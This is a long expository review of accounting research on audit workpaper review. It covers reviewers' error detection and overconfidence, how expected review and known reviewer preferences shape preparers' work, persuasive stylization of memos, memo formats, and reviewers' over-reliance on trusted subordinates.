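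One likely reason is that managers pay less attention to the arithmetic when they know a senior has already checked it. In the illustration, if the manager's detection rate for mechanical errors dropped from 40% to 20%, the pair would miss 32% of them instead of 24%. Seniors might equally be less careful because a manager will read the file after them. We can't tell from the shortfall alone which of the two happened, and hiding the senior's sign-off from the manager would help only if the manager was the one paying less attention.

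### Errors that every reviewer misses

The number of errors that get past every reviewer depends on how much their findings overlap, as well as on each reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a file has 16 errors and each reviewer finds 50% of them. If they find errors independently, one reviewer leaves eight on average, two leave four and three leave two. If they all find the same half, eight remain however many people sign. The results for mixed pairs rule out complete overlap, because reviewers at different ranks find partly different errors. The results don't establish independence, and errors that are hard for everyone will raise the number remaining above the independent figures.

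Some of the surviving errors come to light later by accident. Junior auditors reopen workpapers to answer a question or to tidy the file for the second partner, and may notice a mistake of their own or a colleague's. This helps only if they tell someone. Reporting a mistake at that stage can hurt the auditor's own evaluation and exposes the supervisor who approved the work to criticism.

Gold and colleagues studied this decision with more than 190 auditors from six firms in Germany. In their case, an auditor discovers an error after the detailed review but before the client publishes its accounts. The error strongly suggests a material misstatement in the accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. The researchers varied whether the error was mechanical or conceptual, whether the auditor or a peer had made it, and whether the office treated mistakes as something to learn from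 or as grounds for blame.

Auditors were more willing to report an error in the open office than in the blaming one, and more willing to report their own errors than a peer's. The office climate changed their willingness to report a peer's error but not their own, and they held back on peers' errors only in the blaming office. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. An open climate may therefore recover some of the slips that reviewers missed, but there is no sign that it does the same for mistakes of reasoning. The auditors only said what they would be willing to do in a fictional case, though, and fewer might speak up in a real office, where doing so could embarrass their supervisor.

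### How sure reviewers are of their own judgments

Missed errors would do less harm if reviewers knew when they were likely to have missed some, since they could then reread the page or ask for help. Calibration is the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. If a reviewer makes 20 judgments about possible errors, is 90% sure of each and gets 14 right, the reviewer is 70% accurate and overconfident by 20 percentage points. A reviewer with the same accuracy who was 70% sure each time would be well calibrated.

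Firms were delegating more of the review to staff auditors and seniors, so *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) measured how well each rank's confidence in its judgments about workpaper errors matched its accuracy. The reviewers were overconfident, and the study found no difference in calibration between the two ranks or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

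This overconfidence concerns the reviewer's own reading of the page, and is separate from partners' overconfidence in what their subordinates know. Assigning the review to the other rank would not obviously fix it. A firm might give mechanical checks to staff auditors because they find more of those errors, but it has no reason to expect them to be better than seniors at judging when they have found enough. The comparison did not include managers, who may be better or worse calibrated.

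Overconfidence also undermines attempts to save time by having a second person check only the workpapers the first reviewer felt unsure about. If the rule is to ask for a second opinion whenever confidence falls below 80%, the reviewer in the example, who is 90% sure and right 70% of the time, would never ask for one.

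## How does expecting a review change the preparer's work?

Reviewers miss many of the errors that reach them, but the prospect of a review may lead preparers to make fewer errors. Sam, the staff auditor in the Madison file, may check an invoice twice, knowing that a senior will read the search for unrecorded liabilities. Researchers use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's work to someone else. It can improve a workpaper even if the senior hardly reads it, but it can also lead Sam to write whatever the senior seems to want.

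### How researchers make people accountable

In the basic experiment, participants all do the same task and differ only in what they expect to happen afterwards. Some sign their answers and are told that a superior will review them. Others answer anonymously and are promised that nobody can trace their answers. The review doesn't have to take place, because the researchers are studying the effect of expecting it. Bagley (2007), in *Evaluation Apprehension*, describes an experiment by Lord (1992) in which auditors believed that a senior partner would review their work and learned only afterwards that this was untrue.

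Bagley lists four strengths of accountability: anonymity, review by someone who knows whose work it is, review in which the preparer must give reasons, and review followed by feedback. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007) tested accountability at the strong end of this range. The researchers told auditors at a large firm in Taiwan that their manager would evaluate their answers, that the evaluation would affect their promotion and pay, and that they would have to explain themselves at a meeting a week later.

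Participants don't always take in what researchers tell them. Bagley dropped 33 of 171 auditors because they misidentified their condition, though including them would not have changed the results much. The remaining auditors rated the pressure they felt to perform well on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.75 if they were anonymous and 4.29 if they expected one reviewer. With a gap that small, an experiment can fail to find an effect just because the treatment was weak.

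Auditors also rarely work anonymously. After years of being reviewed, an auditor may keep working as though a senior will check, even when an experimenter promises anonymity. If so, these experiments understate how much review shapes auditors' habits.

### What the extra effort achieves

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed the usual explanation for why accountability helps. People who must answer to someone whose opinion they don't know try to anticipate objections. They look at the evidence from several sides and pay particular attention to whatever doesn't fit. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism.

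Johnson and Kaplan (1991) tested how expecting a review affects the consistency of auditors' judgments. Professional auditors assessed 20 inventory items for the risk of obsolescence, meaning the risk that the client could not sell the goods for their recorded value. One group expected to have their judgments reviewed and to be asked to explain them, while the other group was anonymous. The accountable auditors agreed with one another more and had more insight into their own judgments.

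Self-insight is how accurately people describe their own reasoning. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much weight they gave each piece of information, then comparing their answers with the weights that statistically best predict their judgments. A preparer's self-insight helps the reviewer. If the preparer says an assessment was based mainly on an item's age when it was actually based on recent sales, the reviewer will check the wrong figure.

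Consensus and self-insight don't show that the accountable auditors were right. The treatment also combined a review with a demand for explanations, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the improvement. An auditor might be accountable for a number without having to defend it in words. In a published comment on the experiment, Peecher and a co-author argued for clearer definitions of accountability and justification.

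Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, asked which biases extra effort should be able to correct. Some biases arise because people save effort. The recency effect is one of these, because someone who goes back over the whole file can correct for the order in which they read it. Others come from the information itself. Under the curse of knowledge, for example, people who know how something turned out can't fully set that knowledge aside, however hard they try. An auditor who has heard that a company later failed will tend to overestimate how clearly its earlier accounts pointed to failure.

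The results fitted this prediction. MBA students judging whether a company could stay in business showed recency when they were anonymous, but not when they had to answer to their professors. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in students or professional auditors. However, the auditors showed no recency even without accountability, so Kennedy's evidence that an expected review removes it comes only from students.

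Kennedy suggested that the auditors had carried over careful habits from a job in which someone always checks their work. Messier and Tubbs found less recency bias in more experienced auditors and offered experience as an alternative explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate because experienced auditors have also spent longer under review.

An auditor who has worked for a client before is likely to arrive with expectations, and may pay less attention to evidence against them. Tan (1995), in *Effects of Expectations, Prior Involvement, and Review Awareness on Memory*, studied whether knowing about a coming review changes what auditors remember and how they judge a client's financial viability. According to Bagley, the auditors who were accountable to superiors made better assessments. This result is closer to evidence of accuracy than Johnson and Kaplan's measures are. It also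 suggests that review can help auditors who already know the client, who are the ones a firm most often sends back.

Expecting a review also changes what auditors write down. In *Justification of Decisions in Auditing* (Koonce, Anderson and Marchant, 1995), auditors wrote memos justifying their audit plans. They had received evidence that supported the client's explanation of an unexpected change, evidence that conflicted with it, or no evidence. Auditors who expected a review wrote more justifications. Auditors also wrote more when they had conflicting evidence or none than when they had supporting evidence, and they were more likely to mention conflicting evidence than supporting evidence.

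A reviewer benefits from seeing the conflicting evidence written down. But a longer list of reasons does not show that the plan was better, and an auditor can think of reasons after deciding. The extra writing and checking also take time, which is why Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000) studied accountability together with tight time budgets.

### When trying harder doesn't help

Extra effort can't improve work that was already as good as the preparer could make it, or work the preparer doesn't know how to do. Tan and Kao (1999), in *Accountability effects on auditors' performance*, tested this with staff auditors, seniors and managers. In the easy task, which resembled Sam's, participants listed tests of a client's controls over its bills and tests that would uncover unrecorded liabilities. In the hard task, they saw changes in a company's financial ratios and listed accounting errors that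 could have caused them. An error is a plausible answer only if it explains the direction of every change, so one that explains a rising profit margin but not slower inventory turnover doesn't count.

Accountability made no difference on the easy task. On the moderately hard task it helped auditors who knew more about the subject, and on the hard task it helped those who had both knowledge and general problem-solving ability.

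Some invented numbers show why. Suppose anonymous auditors think of half the explanations they know, and accountable auditors keep going until they have thought of 80%. Accountability then takes an auditor who knows ten explanations from five to eight, but takes one who knows only two from one to 1.6. The second auditor could not get past two, however long they spent.

Bagley also reports that accountability improved performance on the hard task among auditors low in both knowledge and ability, and takes this to mean that effort can substitute for knowledge and ability. But if it can, auditors with only one of the two should also have improved, and Bagley reports no such improvement. It seems safer to treat this result as unexplained.

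Bagley gave the easy and hard tasks to 136 auditors, mostly junior staff, and varied how many reviewers they expected, which matters for layered sign-off. Some auditors were anonymous, some expected a manager's review, and others expected a manager's review with feedback, a possible second review by a partner, and a roughly 5% chance of inspection by a panel of professors standing in for the PCAOB. On the hard task, anonymous auditors listed 1.60 plausible errors on average, those with one reviewer 1.64, and those with several reviewers 1.66. Auditors who expected several reviewers were more anxious than those who expected one, but their answers were no better.

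The hard task may have been too hard for this group. Tan and Kao's participants, who included managers, averaged about 2.68 plausible errors. Bagley's result is therefore weak evidence that additional reviewers never improve a preparer's work. It does show that adding reviewers can make preparers more anxious without visibly improving their work.

Accountability can also make auditors more cautious. Lord's auditors were less likely to accept a questionable accounting treatment when they expected the senior partner to review their decision. *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments* (DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor, 2006) examined how large a misstatement auditors thought would matter to investors. According to Bagley's summary, auditors who had to give reasons or would receive feedback made more conservative and less varied judgments than those who were anonymous or expected only a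 review. This caution protects investors if auditors are usually too lenient, but otherwise it adds unnecessary testing. The experiment can't show which is the case because it had no correct answer to compare the judgments with.

Thinking about more evidence can even make judgment worse if some of it is irrelevant. People tend to react less to a relevant fact when it comes with irrelevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Suppose Sam finds a large unpaid invoice and also learns that the supplier has a new logo and a long history. Those extra details might make Sam worry less about the invoice, though they shouldn't.

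Two accounts of the audit research differ on whether expecting a review makes auditors read too much into irrelevant information, but in neither does it fix the problem. Duh, Lin and Liao (2016), in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, cite two 1997 studies as evidence that accountability leads auditors to make this error. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier audit studies found accountability did not change how much irrelevant information affected auditors' judgments.

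### When the preparer knows what the reviewer thinks

Pre-emptive self-criticism depends on not knowing the reviewer's opinion. A preparer who knows it can simply agree instead of anticipating objections. Bagley describes an experiment by Tan, Jubb and Houghton (1997) in which some auditors saw the reviewer's assessment of obsolete inventory before making their own. They shifted their assessments towards the reviewer's and put in less effort than auditors who hadn't seen it.

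Peecher (1996), in *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions*, studied a more common situation, in which the preparer knows the reviewer's attitude but not the reviewer's answer. A client had explained an unexpected change that raised its income. One group of auditors was encouraged to use the client's insights and save time, another was told to be objective, and a third was told to be sceptical. Each auditor judged a client of high integrity and one of low integrity.

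Auditors whose reviewer encouraged them to trust the client found its explanation more plausible than the other two groups did, but only when the client seemed honest. Preparers therefore seem to follow the reviewer when the facts allow it. Duh and colleagues (2007) point out a weakness in the design: seeing both kinds of client may have made the auditors unusually alert to integrity.

Auditors might change their stated opinion only out of politeness to a reviewer. *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy* (Turner, 2001) examined how auditors searched for evidence before reaching an opinion. The auditors assessed whether a client would collect the money its customers owed. Some had a reviewer who worried about time spent looking for evidence against the client's explanations. These auditors examined fewer pieces of evidence than those with a sceptical reviewer, and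 a larger share of their search followed leads from the client. Auditors who didn't know the reviewer's preference generally behaved as though the reviewer were sceptical.

Duh and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in what auditors wrote down. Auditors with three to five years' experience rated how well a client's explanation accounted for a change in the money customers owed it, then listed the evidence they had considered. The averages for those who expected to meet their manager face to face were:

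| Manager's attitude to the client's explanation | Rating of the explanation (1–10) | Supporting items listed | Opposing items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| Unknown | 5.83 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| Trusting | 6.92 | 2.85 | 0.08 |

All the auditors had the same case file, and both groups listed about three items per person. But the 13 auditors with a trusting manager listed one opposing item in total, compared with 32 for the 13 with a sceptical manager.

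The ratings differed by only about one point, so a reviewer who compared conclusions would see much less of the problem than one who compared the evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the auditors overlooked the opposing evidence or left it out on purpose. Either way, the manager receives a workpaper with almost nothing to disagree with. These differences were smaller among auditors who expected a review by email, so the form of the review matters too. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) also compared face-to-face with electronic review.

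Preparers may have less room to lean towards their manager's view when the task is more structured. In the 2007 experiment, Duh and colleagues asked auditors to rate how likely a client's explanation was to be true, from 0 to 100, both before and after they read the case and learned the manager's attitude. For an unexplained rise in profit margin, auditors with a trusting manager raised their estimate by 7.5 points, while those with a sceptical manager lowered theirs by 8.5. For a more structured test, in which two of 32 purchase orders had the wrong price, estimates fell by 7 to 9 points whatever the manager's attitude.

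These shifts are probably smaller than they look. By chance, the auditors with a trusting manager started lower, at 62.5 against 73, and the groups' final answers of 70 and 65 did not differ significantly. An analysis that adjusted for the starting points still found an effect of the manager's attitude, but each group had only 11 to 13 members. The explanation is still plausible, because an auditor with clear rules for what counts as a failed control has less freedom to find the answer a manager would like.

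Preparers also answer to people other than the reviewer. Bagley describes two experiments (Gramling, 1999; Bierstaker and Wright, 2001) in which the client pressed for lower fees and the partner's preferences varied. The client's pressure affected the auditors' planning decisions, but the partner's preferences had no significant effect.

### Learning the reviewer's view before or after the evidence

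An auditor who agrees with a partner may have read the evidence fairly and then given the answer the partner wants, or may have read the evidence differently because of what the partner thinks. *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002) separated these two possibilities by varying when auditors learned the partner's view.

The auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it first rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer to it. Both groups could defer to the partner in their final judgments, so deference alone would not explain the difference. It arose because the early group distorted the evidence while reading it.

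Wilks was interested in timing because firms were moving towards real-time review, in which supervisors discuss the work while it is under way. This lets a partner correct a mistaken approach before a preparer wastes a week on it. The preparer also hears the partner's opinion sooner.

In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors anticipate this. They expected subordinates to agree with supervisors, but did not expect learning the supervisor's view earlier to increase that agreement. A partner with these expectations can discount staff's agreement somewhat, but will discount it too little if staff learned the partner's view early.

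People distort evidence even without a partner's opinion to follow. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) studied auditors and salespeople choosing between two alternatives. Both groups read new information as favouring whichever option they already leaned towards, though auditors did so less. Accountability reduced the distortion somewhat for salespeople and not at all for auditors. If auditors already work as though someone will check, as Kennedy suggested, announcing a review would add little, and routine review has failed to remove the distortion that remains.

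The partner's review is also less valuable when the preparer has already adopted the partner's view. As in the earlier pooling example, a second judgment adds less when its errors are correlated with those of the first, and telling the preparer the partner's view early raises that correlation. The partner may then mistake the preparer's agreement for independent confirmation.

### What the preparer has to justify

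An expected review is most likely to improve a judgment when the preparer has the knowledge the task requires, might otherwise stop too early, and doesn't know what the reviewer thinks. Firms can help with the first condition by choosing who does the work. The third is harder to arrange because preparers often know their reviewers' preferences, as Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman reported. Preparers also have a reason to act on those preferences. Duh and colleagues (2016) cite a study by Tan and Shankar (2010) in which subordinates received better performance ratings when their workpapers matched the reviewer's opinion.

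Reviewers who can't hide their views can still choose what they ask preparers to explain. In the experiments by Duh and colleagues, the trusting manager expected auditors to justify extra hours, while the sceptical manager expected them to justify accepting the client's word. The treatments therefore changed both the manager's attitude and which choice auditors had to justify. Changing what they had to justify might matter even if the manager's attitude stayed the same.

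*The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* studied people using a tool that recommends answers. Those who had to justify themselves only when they disagreed with the tool agreed with it more often. There was some evidence that they also performed better than people who had to justify every answer, so added agreement isn't always harmful. Its effect depends on how often the tool, or in a review the reviewer, is right.

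Asking preparers for reasons as well as a conclusion may also help, since psychologists have found that people often decide better when they must justify how they reached a decision than when they must justify only the result. But in the 2016 experiment, auditors with a trusting manager listed almost no opposing evidence, even though they knew they would have to give the manager a rationale. They could satisfy that request with reasons that all supported the same conclusion.

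Reviewers can also make a more specific request, asking preparers for other explanations of the same facts. Peecher (1994), in *Consequentiality, justification and auditors' decision processes*, found that such requests affected how readily participants accepted a client's explanation, but that the effect depended on the reviewer's preferences and on what participants knew about the client. Duh and colleagues (2007) suggest counter-explanations, or memos that set out both sides, as possible remedies, but note that their effect on the quality of review still needs testing. With a two-sided memo, even a preparer who wants to agree would have to fill the space for contrary evidence or leave it visibly empty.

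## Do preparers write workpapers to persuade, and can reviewers tell?

In the Madison file, Sam chose which documents to examine, what to write down and what to put first. The senior who read the result would normally also have a say in Sam's performance rating. Rich, Solomon and Trotman (1997), in *The Audit Review Process*, argued that a workpaper is partly an attempt to persuade, because the preparer wants the reviewer to approve the work and selects the evidence the reviewer will see.

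A reviewer who knows this has to work out how much of a tidy case comes from the client's accounts and how much from the preparer's wish for approval. The reviewer risks approving a weak conclusion by discounting the case too little, or redoing sound work by discounting it too much. Once the senior has approved Sam's search, the senior becomes the preparer of a file that the manager will judge, and the manager later becomes the preparer for the partner.

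In *Persuasion in Auditing*, Brown (2021) defines persuasion as a strategic attempt to influence what someone believes or does. Brown says preparers try to persuade reviewers that their work is adequate and complete. Reviewers can test what a workpaper includes, but completeness is harder to check because they have to look elsewhere for what is missing.

### Harmless and harmful stylization

Some stylization misleads nobody. If the senior likes a summary table at the top of each workpaper, Sam can add one to help the senior read the file faster. But Sam might find a delivery slip suggesting that one of the unpaid bills belongs to the following year, and leave it out because it complicates the conclusion. The senior would then have one less reason to question the $194,318. As a rough test, stylization is misleading if a competent auditor could reach a different conclusion from the full evidence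 than from the workpaper.

Other cases are harder to classify. Sam might include the delivery slip but mention it only in a footnote on the last page. Or Sam might do extra testing in an area the senior worries about. This improves the audit if the senior is worried about the right thing, but it leaves fewer hours for other tests.

Preparers learn a reviewer's tastes partly from review notes. Ater, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *Audit roles and the review process*, surveyed 215 auditors of all ranks at the Big Four firms and one other international firm. Reviewers believed their notes were mainly about conclusions, while preparers thought the notes were about both conclusions and documentation. A senior who questions a preparer's evidence and also corrects the wording may consider the wording a side issue, while the preparer takes the correction as an instruction for next time. Reviewers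 may therefore be unintentionally teaching their staff to polish workpapers.

### What auditors say they do

The evidence that auditors stylize on real engagements is self-reported. In *Audit Review*, Gibbins and Trotman (2002) surveyed audit managers about actual audits, including their dealings with the preparers below them and the partners above them. The managers' stylizing for partners was "pervasive" and affected the audit work itself as well as the documentation. But there was only weak evidence that managers noticed preparers stylizing for them.

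Fargher and colleagues also found that very experienced seniors and managers in the public sector were much clearer about their own stylizing than about anyone else's. Both ranks believed that reviewers differed substantially in what they focused on, and adjusted the presentation and content of their workpapers to suit the reviewer.

One explanation is that successful stylization is hard to see, because a workpaper that fits the reviewer's preferences looks like a good workpaper. Another possibility is that seniors stylize less for managers than managers do for partners, so managers have less to notice. The public-sector results count against the second explanation, since seniors there also reported stylizing. They don't rule it out, because the two ranks differed in how far they responded to reviewers' preferences.

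Reviewers are also fairly predictable. Gibbins and Trotman found that how much a manager reviewed depended particularly on the manager's personal style, which was quite stable from one audit to the next. Managers believed that good reviews emphasised key issues and risks over detail. A preparer who has worked with a manager can probably guess which pages that manager will read closely.

These are auditors' own accounts of past audits. Peecher (2002), in *A Discussion of "Audit Review"*, describes the questionnaire as exploring what auditors "judge to influence review quality", which is different from measuring that quality. A questionnaire also cannot show how often the changes to content were harmful. A manager who reports adjusting a file for a partner may have added a test the partner wanted or left out a doubt the partner needed to know about.

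### One-sided files without any intent to persuade

An honest preparer can also produce a one-sided file. Ricchiute (1998), in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, reproduced the two stages in which auditors decide whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. A senior makes an initial decision and then documents the evidence. A partner makes the final decision from the evidence the senior filed.

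The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognised. Under Brown's definition this isn't persuasion, because the senior has no strategy, but the partner may still receive a slanted file. A reviewer who looks only for signs of dishonesty would miss the slant.

The order in which the seniors arranged the evidence also affected the partners' decisions, so a senior can influence a partner without omitting anything from the file. Partners are usually the most experienced people on an audit, so this fits with Messier and Tubbs finding only weak evidence that experience helps reviewers deal with recency.

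*The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation and on partners' decisions* (Ricchiute, 1999) examines the whole process from the senior's decision to the partner's. If seniors remember the evidence in a way that favours their decision and then write the file from memory, the partner will treat the file as support for the decision that shaped it. Documenting the evidence before deciding would reduce this problem, though a senior may well have formed a view by then.

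### Do reviewers discount a slanted memo?

Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, tested whether reviewers respond to stylization. Auditors reviewed a preparer's memo on whether the client's major customer would pay what it owed. The preparer concluded either that it would or that it would not. The memo was either neutral or stylized, meaning that it emphasised the evidence for the conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was stylized.

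This result is more encouraging than the questionnaires, in which managers showed little awareness that preparers were writing to persuade them. Both results can be right, because the stylized memo played down the contrary evidence but still included it, so an attentive reader could notice. A real preparer might have left it out. Reviewers might also distrust an argument that looks too neat without concluding that the preparer wrote it to please them.

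Relying less on a slanted memo is sensible but has limits. In an invented set of 1,000 accounts, 200 are misstated. Candid preparers report worrying evidence for 90% of the misstated accounts and 10% of the sound ones, while selective preparers never report any. A "clean" memo contains no worrying evidence.

| Share of preparers who are selective | Clean memos, misstated accounts | Clean memos, sound accounts | Share of clean memos that are wrong |
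|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Half | 110 | 760 | 12.6% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If half of the preparers are selective, a reviewer who assumes that everyone is candid will estimate the risk of misstatement behind a clean memo at about 3%, when it is about 13%. A reviewer who knows how common selectivity is can correct the estimate, but the correction applies equally to every clean memo. It therefore makes the reviewer warier of candid preparers too, and it doesn't identify the 110 misstated accounts. To find those, the reviewer has to recognise which memos are selective or go back to the underlying evidence.

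Preparers can also influence reviewers with remarks that have little to do with the account. Bloomberg BNA reported on an online study of 119 managers and senior managers from two Big Four firms, who reviewed a senior's judgment about whether to write down a client's inventory. They all had the same background information, which described the client's staff as competent and the audit risk as low, but their recommendations could differ widely depending on whether the preparer had found the client's controller, its head of accounting, "extremely pleasant" or "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending". A reviewer who watches for missing evidence might not think to discount such a comment.

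### When reviewers' habits get in the way

Stylization affects which errors are left for the reviewer to find. A preparer who is short of time and knows the manager cares about conclusions may perfect those and neglect the documentation. In *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, Tan and Trotman (2003) studied how well reviewers of different ranks found conclusion errors and documentation errors when the preparer had emphasised one type over the other. They also considered how sensitive each reviewer was to stylization.

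Reviewers come to a file with what Tan and Trotman call cognitive templates, mental patterns that guide what they look for. These templates could help or hinder reviewers in responding to stylization, depending on how sensitive they were to it. Review therefore produced both gains and losses.

A rough calculation shows why it matters which errors the preparer fixes. In this example, a draft has ten conclusion errors and ten documentation errors, and the preparer has time to fix six. The manager then catches 60% of the remaining conclusion errors and 40% of the documentation errors.

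| Errors the preparer fixes | Conclusion errors that survive review | Documentation errors that survive review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conclusion errors | 1.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Three of each | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Six documentation errors | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The fewest errors remain after review when the preparer works on what the manager checks least well. But preparers who want to impress the manager have a reason to work on what the manager checks best, so they spend their time on errors the manager would often have caught anyway.

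A manager who expected this could shift attention to the documentation. If the manager's two detection rates were swapped, the total in the first row would fall from 7.6 to 6.4, but 2.4 conclusion errors would remain instead of 1.6. Since a wrong conclusion usually does more harm than a gap in the record, the manager might do better not to adjust. To adjust well, a reviewer has to guess what the preparer neglected and judge whether it is worth looking for.

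Tan and Trotman concluded that comparisons between ranks should take account of how preparers and reviewers interact. This qualifies Ramsay's finding that managers have an advantage in detecting conceptual errors. In files like the ones Ramsay used, the errors were planted by experimenters who weren't trying to please a particular reader. On a real engagement, the managers' advantage may depend partly on what the preparer expected the manager to look for.

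### Does a required format help?

Firms could give preparers less freedom by prescribing the memo's structure, for example by requiring the two-sided memo that Duh and colleagues suggested. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three formats. A supporting memo gives the evidence for the preparer's assessment. A balanced memo gives the important evidence on both sides. A component memo covers both sides separately for each part of the task.

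The auditors assessed a client's control environment, the attitudes and organisation on which a company's other controls depend. The case came from a real company that had suffered a fraud. Preparers who used the component memo without restrictions thought the control environment was more likely to prevent fraud than the other preparers did, even though the component memo sounds like the most thorough format. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that a company can have more good features than bad ones even while someone is stealing from it, so an auditor who goes through the parts one by one will spend most of the memo on the good features.

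The review format also affected reviewers' judgments. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006) reported in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* that electronic review may affect reviewers through preparers' documentation.

A follow-up experiment gives a closer look at what passes from preparer to reviewer. Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, paired 54 preparers, mostly seniors, with 54 reviewers, mostly managers. The preparers read 126 items of evidence about a similar client and wrote one of the three memos. They then rated four serious weaknesses, such as management's attitude to overriding controls, from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). The reviewers read the memo and the preparer's ratings before giving their own. Lower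 ratings were closer to the truth. The averages were:

| Memo | Positive items written down | Negative items written down | Preparers' rating | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 7.9 | 13.1 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 14.6 | 13.3 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Component | 33.4 | 18.5 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

The preparers who wrote component memos recorded more negative evidence than the other two groups, but judged the weaknesses most leniently. The researchers attribute this to each item counting for less as the list gets longer, so that a few weaknesses have less effect among many strengths. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the client's strengths, so the other preparers weren't just more pessimistic in general.

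As Agoglia and colleagues note, the PCAOB's documentation standard requires auditors to record relevant information that is inconsistent with their conclusions. A long component memo could easily satisfy that rule. A reviewer who checked only whether the unfavorable evidence was in the file would have accepted the memos whose writers had most underrated that evidence.

Balanced memos, which gave both sides, did no better than supporting memos. But most of the evidence in the supporting memos was negative, so these preparers were mainly giving reasons for a correct assessment. We can't tell from this experiment how a supporting memo would turn out if the preparer had reached the wrong conclusion or wanted to please a trusting manager.

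### How much reviewers recover

The reviewers in this experiment corrected roughly two-thirds of the distortion. Preparers who wrote component memos rated the weaknesses about 1.7 points more leniently, on average, than the other preparers. Among reviewers, the gap was about 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

Experienced reviewers did most of the correcting. Among those who read component memos, the half with more experience reviewing such assessments gave an average rating of 3.79, similar to the ratings from reviewers of the other memos. The less experienced half averaged 5.03. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 54 pairs were divided among three formats, which left only about nine people in each half, and because the reviewers rated their own experience. In an analysis of all the pairs, however, experience also mattered more when the preparer had used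 a component memo.

The researchers gave these reviewers the same client information as the preparers, which reviewers often lack, so they could correct a misleading memo by reading the original evidence. In Ricchiute's setting, by contrast, the partner decides from what the senior filed. None of these experiments tested the most worrying case, in which a preparer deliberately leaves out contrary evidence and the reviewer has nothing else to consult. The two-thirds figure is probably closer to the most a reviewer can recover than to what reviewers recover on a typical file.

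Omissions can also compound when each person summarizes the evidence for the next, so the last summary can look reassuring even if no single one was very selective. If a staff auditor, a senior and a manager each pass on all the supporting evidence but only 70% of the contrary evidence that reaches them, the partner sees 0.7³, or about 34%, of the contrary evidence. If each passes on 90%, the partner sees about 73%.

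The partner could raise the 34% to 70% by reading the staff auditor's workpaper instead of the summaries, because the workpaper still contains whatever the senior and manager dropped. The remaining 30% never reached the file, so a reviewer could find it only by going back to the client's records and repeating part of the audit.

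## When do reviewers rely too much on the preparer?

Repeating a preparer's work can uncover things that never reached the workpaper, but a reviewer who repeated everything would be doing the audit twice, so every reviewer takes some work on trust. Reviewers can sensibly check a proven colleague less closely, but they rely too much on a preparer when they trust that person more than the preparer's accuracy warrants.

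### How much trust is reasonable?

Here are some invented figures for the Madison file. Redoing one of Sam's tests costs the firm $500 of a senior's time and catches an error, if there is one, half the time. An uncaught error costs the firm $20,000 on average. If Sam gets a share p of the tests wrong, redoing a test saves p × 0.5 × $20,000 on average, which is more than the $500 cost only if p is above 5%.

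If Sam gets 2% of tests wrong, redoing one saves $200 on average and isn't worth the senior's time. If a less careful colleague gets 10% wrong, redoing one saves $1,000, so the senior is right to treat the two differently. But a senior who believes the colleague's error rate is 4% will skip checks worth doing, at an average loss of $500 per test. To identify over-reliance, we need to know how accurate the preparer was as well as how little the reviewer checked.

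Experienced reviewers respond to how competent a preparer seems. Abdolmohammadi and Reinstein (2015), in *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence*, studied managers, senior managers and partners. The subordinate's perceived competence affected these reviewers' judgments, but the client's did not. The researchers had expected the client's competence to matter at least when the subordinate seemed weak, but found no support for this. They suggest that reviewers may have become more sceptical of clients since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the regulation of American auditors. The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers adjusted by the right amount for the subordinate's competence.

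### The name on the memo

A preparer's reputation can also change how highly a reviewer rates the same work. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, tested this with managers and seniors from real audit teams, all of whom their firm had classified as either outstanding or average. Each manager evaluated memos written by one outstanding senior and one average senior, first with the seniors' names on the memos and later with the names removed.

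Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher than the average seniors' memos only when they could see the seniors' names. Outstanding managers did not appear to be influenced by the names.

If the outstanding seniors had just written better memos, average managers should have preferred them without the names too. But every manager saw the names first, so reading a memo for the second time might also have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, some managers may have recognised a senior's writing even without a name, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of knowing who wrote the memo.

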